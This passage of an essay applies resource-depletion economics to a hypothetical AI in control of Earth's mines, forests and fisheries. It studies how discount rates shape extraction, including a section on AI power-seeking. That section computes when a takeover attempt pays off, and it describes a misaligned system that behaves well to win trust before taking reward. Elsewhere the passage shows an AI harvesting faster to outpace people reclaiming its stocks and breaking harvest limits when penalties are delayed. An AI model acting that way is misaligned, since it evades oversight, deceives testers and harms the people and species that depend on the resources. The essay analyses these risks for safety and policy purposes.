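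If fish cost more to catch as they become scarce, that would protect some of these stocks, as it does under an impatient human owner. A designer can also avoid the problem by choosing a yearly discount rate first and calculating γ from it. For a rate of 3 percent a year, γ should be 0.970 with yearly limits, 0.9975 with monthly limits and 0.99992 with daily ones. A manager with any of these settings would be equally patient and would keep some of every stock in the table.

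## Would an impatient AI in charge of Earth's resources deplete them faster than a patient one?

An AI system that sets the catch for a fishery can only choose how many fish to take, but one in charge of all the world's mines, forests and fisheries could also choose what to build with the proceeds. If it had nothing profitable to build, an impatient system would deplete the stocks faster than a patient one. But if whales and forests grew much more slowly than money invested in machines, even a patient system would sell nearly all of them, and it might end up using more of the planet than an impatient one.

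Hotelling and Clark wrote about human owners, and nobody has observed an AI in charge of Earth's resources. Applying their results to an AI is therefore an inference, and it can only be as sound as its premises.

### Four premises

The argument assumes that:

1. the AI picks the plan with the largest discounted sum of payoffs, at a discount rate δ;
2. it controls the stocks, so nobody else can harvest them or stop it from harvesting;
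3. it has no outside lender to borrow from and no outside owner to pay;
4. it values the stocks only for what they yield.

If all four hold, a higher δ makes the AI use up ore sooner, and above some threshold the AI eliminates the living stocks. Manzoor (2017), in *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance*, found a similar threshold in a model of consumers who share a natural resource. Consumption became unsustainable once the discount rate on future utility passed a certain level.

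A reinforcement-learning system comes closest to maximizing a discounted sum of rewards, because its developer trains it to do so, though it may not pursue that sum in new situations. Most language models fit this description poorly, because they choose inconsistently between payments at different dates. An AI whose discount rate falls with delay could foresee that it would later depart from its original plan. If it could rewrite its own decision rules, it would have a reason to commit to that plan on the first day, which a government that can't bind its successors is unable to do. An AI with a constant rate would have no such reason to change itself, so it would stay as impatient as it started.

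It is a much bigger assumption that one AI would control the stocks. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that classic accounts of the danger from AI depend heavily on the idea that an AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Otherwise, an AI deciding whether to seek power faces much more complicated trade-offs. If several AIs shared the stocks, they would be like fishing fleets under open access and could deplete the stocks however patient they were.

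An AI might also be unsure of keeping control of the stocks. If its own discount rate is 1 percent and it expects people to take the stocks back at a hazard rate of 20 percent a year, it behaves like an AI with a discount rate of 21 percent, provided it places no value on what happens to the stocks afterwards. A credible threat to remove a patient AI could therefore make it harvest faster.

An AI that ran one oil company could borrow from outside lenders, in which case its impatience might affect only when it spent the money. An AI that ran the whole economy would have nobody to borrow from.

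Whether the last premise holds depends on what the AI's designers built it to value. The owner in Clark's model values a whale only as a quantity of goods, but many people would pay to keep whales alive. An AI that counted only people's welfare would still leave many species unprotected. Tisdell (2009) points out in *Notes on Biodiversity Conservation, The Rate of Interest and Discounting* that even a planner with a discount rate of zero could let a species die out if it adds nothing to human welfare, or if keeping it costs more than it is worth to people.

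### A finite stock that people need to survive

People could live without ore and whales. Koopmans (1974), in *Proof for a Case where Discounting Advances the Doomsday*, studied a planner in charge of a finite resource that people need to stay alive. The population is constant and needs at least m units a year, and everyone dies when the stock S runs out, so the population can survive for at most S/m years.

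The planner chooses the amount c that people use each year, which determines the date T when the stock runs out. It maximizes the discounted sum of a yearly utility v(c), which rises more and more slowly as c grows. Koopmans set v(m) to zero, where m is the amount needed for bare survival, so a year at m counts the same as a year in which nobody is alive.

He proved that there is exactly one best plan for every discount rate. If δ is zero, people use a constant amount ĉ every year, where

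v(ĉ) = ĉ·v′(ĉ).

An extra year of life at this level adds v(ĉ). It also takes ĉ units away from other years, and each of those units was worth v′(ĉ). The planner stops extending life when the gain equals the loss. If δ is above zero, the best plan satisfies

e^(−δt)·v′(c(t)) = e^(−δT)·v′(ĉ).

Use then starts high and falls to ĉ at the moment the stock runs out. A higher δ makes use fall faster and the stock run out sooner.

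Take a stock of 100 units, a minimum of one unit a year, and a utility equal to the square root of c − 1. The formula for ĉ gives two units a year. With discounting, the best plan is c(t) = 1 + e^(2δ(T−t)), and setting total use equal to 100 gives the date of the end:

| Discount rate | Use in the first year (units a year) | Years until everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 50.0 |
| 1% | 3.2 | 39.6 |
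| 2% | 4.7 | 32.7 |
| 5% | 9.8 | 21.8 |
| 10% | 19.1 | 14.5 |
| 20% | 38.4 | 9.1 |

The planner with a discount rate of 5 percent gives people nearly ten times what they need at first, and they die in the twenty-second year. With a discount rate of 20 percent, a stock that could have lasted a century lasts nine years.

A planner that doesn't discount still ends human life after 50 years, though the stock could support 100, because it prefers 50 comfortable years to 100 bare ones. Hotelling remarked in 1931 that whatever rate of production anyone proposes, somebody will point to the eventual exhaustion and urge more delay. In Koopmans's model, the right amount of delay depends on how much a year of bare survival is worth. If we add 1 to the utility of every year that people are alive, a year of bare survival is worth as much as a year of consuming two units was before. The planner with no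 discounting then makes the stock last 85 years, and the planner with a 5 percent discount rate makes it last 36.

The theorem doesn't allow for substitutes or regrowth. If people could live off a forest or fishery that grew by at least m units a year, they wouldn't have to die out, and their survival would depend on whether the planner kept the stock. Koopmans's planner also cares about the people. An AI that used the same stock for its own purposes might not keep them alive even for nine years.

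### Turning whales into machines

So far the planner can only use the resource or leave it alone. A planner in charge of an economy could also exchange the harvest for machines, which earn a return. Swanson (1994), in *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised*, treats extinction as the result of such exchanges. A state choosing the best mix of assets keeps the resources that are valuable and grow quickly, and the others decline towards extinction.

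Suppose the planner can always exchange a whale for machines worth p, and the machines earn a constant return i that the planner can reinvest. A whale left in the sea grows at its own rate of return, F′(x), so after t years it is worth p·e^(F′(x)t), while the machines are worth p·e^(it). If i is higher than F′(x), the machines are worth more at every later date, so the planner could sell the whale, provide everything it had intended to provide in every year, and have something left over.

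Patient and impatient planners both do better by selling whales until F′(x) = i, whatever their discount rate δ, and by selling all of them if i is at least as high as the whales' intrinsic growth rate, r. If whales grow at 5 percent and machines earn 30 percent, a whale left alone for ten years becomes 1.65 whales, while the machines bought by selling it become 20 times as valuable. Both planners therefore sell the whole herd now, but the patient one reinvests more of the proceeds and spends less.

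This assumes that machines keep earning 30 percent forever. In practice, the return falls as a planner builds more machines, because it puts the first ones to the best uses. A planner with no outside lender keeps adding machines until their return falls to its own rate of pure time preference, ρ, and then has no reason to save more. Whales may then be a better investment than more machines. A planner that foresees this keeps a few whales alive now if the herd's later growth makes up for the machines it gives up in the meantime.

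Suppose that the return starts at 30 percent and that the gap between it and its final level shrinks by about a tenth a year. The herd has a carrying capacity of 150,000 and an r of 5 percent, as before, and the price of a whale in machines never changes. The best number to spare is:

| Planner's ρ, and final return on machines | Whales spared now | Years without hunting | Herd when hunting resumes |
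|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 750 | 98 | 60,000 |
| 2% | 185 | 117 | 45,000 |
| 3% | 14 | 157 | 30,000 |
| 4% | fewer than one | – | – |
| 5% or more | none | – | – |

From a herd of 75,000 whales, the planner with a ρ of 1 percent sells 99 percent at once. The 750 it spares are worth about five times as much alive as dead, because in a century their descendants will provide 1,800 whales a year. A planner with a ρ of 5 percent or more never has a reason to spare any. The lower ρ therefore matters, but only as the difference between extinction and a small herd that has to survive a century of accidents. If the return on machines fell a third as fast, even the planner at 1 percent would spare less than one whale.

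Patience can also harm other species, because patient planners build more. If machines account for a third of output, and land and other fixed inputs account for the rest, the return on machines falls from 30 percent to 10 percent when there are about five times as many, and to 1 percent when there are about 164 times as many. A planner with a ρ of 10 percent stops building at the first point, and one with a ρ of 1 percent stops at the second. If the machines need ore, land and somewhere to put their waste, the patient planner may do more damage to everything else.

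Tisdell makes the same point about whole economies. He regards the build-up of man-made capital as the main threat to other species, so he thinks the effect of a higher interest rate depends on why it rose. If new inventions make investment more profitable, the rate goes up, people invest more and species suffer. If people become less willing to save, the rate also goes up, but they invest less and species benefit. John Maynard Keynes thought capital might one day become so plentiful that its return fell to zero. Tisdell adds that a society would probably have converted a huge amount of nature into capital by then. TEEB's *Discounting ethics and options for maintaining biodiversity and ecosystem integrity*, a chapter from an international study of the economics of nature, likewise warns that a low discount rate for a whole economy might bring more growth and more destruction.

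A patient planner that values species might preserve less land for them than an impatient one. Rowthorn and Brown (1999), in *When a High Discount Rate Encourages Biodiversity*, added land and species to a standard model of economic growth and found that a high discount rate preserves more land if people readily accept goods in place of species. We can see why in a simplified version where people value the preserved land directly and machines again account for a third of output. An impatient society has fewer machines, so each hectare of farmland produces less, and preserving it means losing less output. But the society is also poorer, so it has more need of that output. Suppose a society with a discount rate of 2 percent preserves half its land. At 8 percent it preserves 67 percent if the elasticity of substitution between goods and preserved land is 2, and 41 percent if it is one half.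 An AI that placed no value on species would preserve none in either case.

### Patience and returns together

A planner without an outside lender can gain from a harvest by using it now or by investing it in machines. In the long run, a living stock is therefore safe only if it grows faster than both the planner's discount rate and the return on machines. The higher of those two rates also determines how the planner treats ore and waste.

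The table compares a patient AI with a discount rate of 1 percent and an impatient one with a rate of 20 percent. The return on investment is constant, at either 1 percent or 30 percent. The ore use figures are calculated with η equal to 1. For waste, suppose that dumping a tonne in a river saves 100 dollars today but causes 4 dollars of harm every year forever, and that the AI counts this harm.

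| Case | Share of remaining ore used each year | Whales kept | Present value of the harm from a tonne of waste | Does the AI dump it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, low return | 1% | 60,000 | $400 | No |
| Patient, high return | 30% | 0 | $13 | Yes |
| Impatient, low return | 20% | 0 | $20 | Yes |
| Impatient, high return | 30% | 0 | $13 | Yes |

When the return on investment is low, the patient AI takes 69 years to use half its ore, and the impatient one takes three and a half. When the return is high, both take a little over two years, so a patient AI with good investments empties a mine faster than an impatient AI with poor ones.

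The figures for a high return hold only while the return lasts, and they assume that machines can make up for whatever the AI loses. If nothing can replace a clean river, the harm from dumping may grow as other goods become more plentiful. If the harm grows by 3 percent a year, its present value becomes infinite for the patient AI with a low return, but at a return of 30 percent it rises only from 13 to 15 dollars.

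Cropper's result implies that even the patient AI with a low return might not save a species that earlier owners had depleted almost to its minimum viable size.

### Would impatience stop an AI from seeking power?

The question is about an AI that is already in charge. Some people in online discussions of AI safety have proposed giving AI systems very high discount rates so that they would never try to take charge. Seizing control of the world takes time, and an agent that cares only about the next hour gains nothing from a plan that pays off next year.

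Suppose that an agent can either use its power now to get what it values or use it to acquire more power, in which case its power grows at a rate g. The agent does better by waiting if g is higher than its discount rate δ. This is Clark's simpler test with power in place of fish. An agent with a high δ therefore neither builds up power nor conserves fish.

The table below combines the two decisions for whales that grow at 5 percent, assuming the agent can exchange whales for power as the planner exchanged them for machines.

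| Discount rate | Power grows by 30% a year | Power grows by 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | Builds up power, using all the whales | Builds up power, keeps some whales |
| 2% to 5% | Builds up power, using all the whales | Doesn't build up power, keeps some whales |
| 5% to 30% | Builds up power, using all the whales | Doesn't build up power, kills all the whales |
| Above 30% | Doesn't build up power, kills all the whales | Doesn't build up power, kills all the whales |

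If whale populations grow faster than an agent's power, only an agent with a discount rate between 2 and 5 percent avoids both dangers. If power grows faster, no discount rate protects the whales, and a steep rate only changes the agent's reason for killing them.

Impatience would be less likely to deter an AI from a sudden takeover than from slow accumulation. If a takeover took ten years and then gave the AI 1,000 times what it could get by using its resources today, the attempt would be worthwhile at any discount rate below 69 percent a year. For a trillionfold gain, the limit would be 276 percent. If the attempt had only a one in ten chance of a 1,000-fold gain, the limit would fall to 46 percent. All of these rates are many times the one at which an owner of a whale stock would choose to hunt it to extinction. An AI impatient enough not to attempt a takeover would therefore also be unfit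 to manage resources that grow.

Participants in these discussions raise other objections. If the first step towards taking over requires no sacrifice, an impatient agent may take it anyway. If power grows quickly enough, a series of plans that each bring a reward within minutes can add up to a dangerous one. An impatient agent has no reason to make sure that the systems it builds are impatient. And it would accept a plan that gains it a little today and ruins the world next year, which is Clark's problem on a larger scale.

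Supporters reply that steep discounting could be useful for testing a system before anyone gives it real power. Suppose a misaligned system can take ten forbidden units of reward now and lose its post, or behave well for a year, win people's trust and then take a billion. A patient system behaves well, and the testers learn nothing. A system with a discount rate above about 1,840 percent a year takes the ten units and reveals its misalignment. The test shows how the impatient system behaves, but a patient version might act differently.

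An impatient AI is also unlikely to take charge by its own efforts. Suppose two AIs start with equal wealth, which earns 5 percent a year. The patient one spends 1 percent of its wealth each year and the impatient one spends 10 percent. After 50 years, the patient one has 7.4 times its original wealth and the impatient one has 8 percent of it, so the patient one owns 99 percent of the total. An impatient AI would probably control Earth's resources only if people handed them over, for example by appointing a system without checking its discount factor.

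### What would protect species and people

Valuing a resource for its own sake can lead either a patient or an impatient agent to preserve it, but only if the value is large enough. In the earlier example, a payment of 200 dollars a year for each living whale would not stop an agent whose machines earn 30 percent from killing them all. With whales selling for 10,000 dollars each, that agent would keep some only if it valued each living whale at more than 2,500 dollars a year. If the value it places on each whale rises as whales become scarce, so that a 1 percent larger herd is always worth an extra 10,000 dollars a year to it, it keeps about 400.

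Discounting weakens this protection, because the future existence of a species is itself a future benefit. TEEB describes an older proposal by the economists Anthony Fisher and John Krutilla to discount the benefits of preserving nature at a lower rate than the benefits of developing it. They reason that a dam wears out, while people will pay more for a wild valley as they get richer. Suppose a dam costs 1 billion dollars, produces electricity worth 120 million a year and floods a valley worth 30 million a year to people. With one discount rate for everything, a planner builds the dam at any rate below 9 percent. A more impatient planner leaves the valley alone, because the construction costs come first. If the planner adds 2 points to the rate for electricity and subtracts 3 points from the rate for the valley, it never builds the dam, whatever rate it starts from.

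A limit on the harvest doesn't depend on what the agent values. TEEB recommends considering safe minimum standards, under which a society avoids irreversible damage unless the social cost of doing so is "unacceptably high". Somebody other than the AI would have to judge what counts as unacceptable. A rule that the herd must never fall below 45,000 whales allows a catch of 1,575 a year forever, under a patient or an impatient manager. A rule that people in Koopmans's example may use no more than two units a year keeps them alive for 50 years under any planner.

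The agent still has a reason to break such a rule. The 45,000 whales are worth 450 million dollars. Invested in machines that return 30 percent, that money could earn 135 million a year, while the whales' annual catch brings in less than 16 million. A delayed penalty may not be enough to deter the agent. Suppose killing 15,000 protected whales brings in 150 million dollars and leads to a fine of 1 billion ten years later. An agent with a discount rate of 20 percent values the fine at 135 million today, so it kills the whales. A patient agent whose best investment returns 1 percent values the fine at 905 million and obeys. But if the patient agent can earn 30 percent, it can invest the 150 million, have about 3 billion after ten years, and pay the fine out of the profits. The rule therefore has to prevent the killing or punish it at once.

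People could also keep ownership of the stocks and make the AI pay for what it uses. If their ownership were secure, the AI's impatience would no longer set the pace of extraction. High returns elsewhere would still encourage depletion, because human owners who could earn 30 percent on machines would also be tempted to sell their whales. But people who value whales would have the right to refuse. TEEB discusses a stronger version, in which future generations have rights to clean air, a stable climate and living species that nobody may trade away. It quotes the economist Daniel Bromley, who says the problem then becomes one of "deciding what, rather than how much, to leave for those who will follow".

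Harvest limits and ownership rights work only if somebody can enforce them against the AI. If the AI controlled every stock and nobody could stop it, as the second premise supposes, only the values it already had would protect them.
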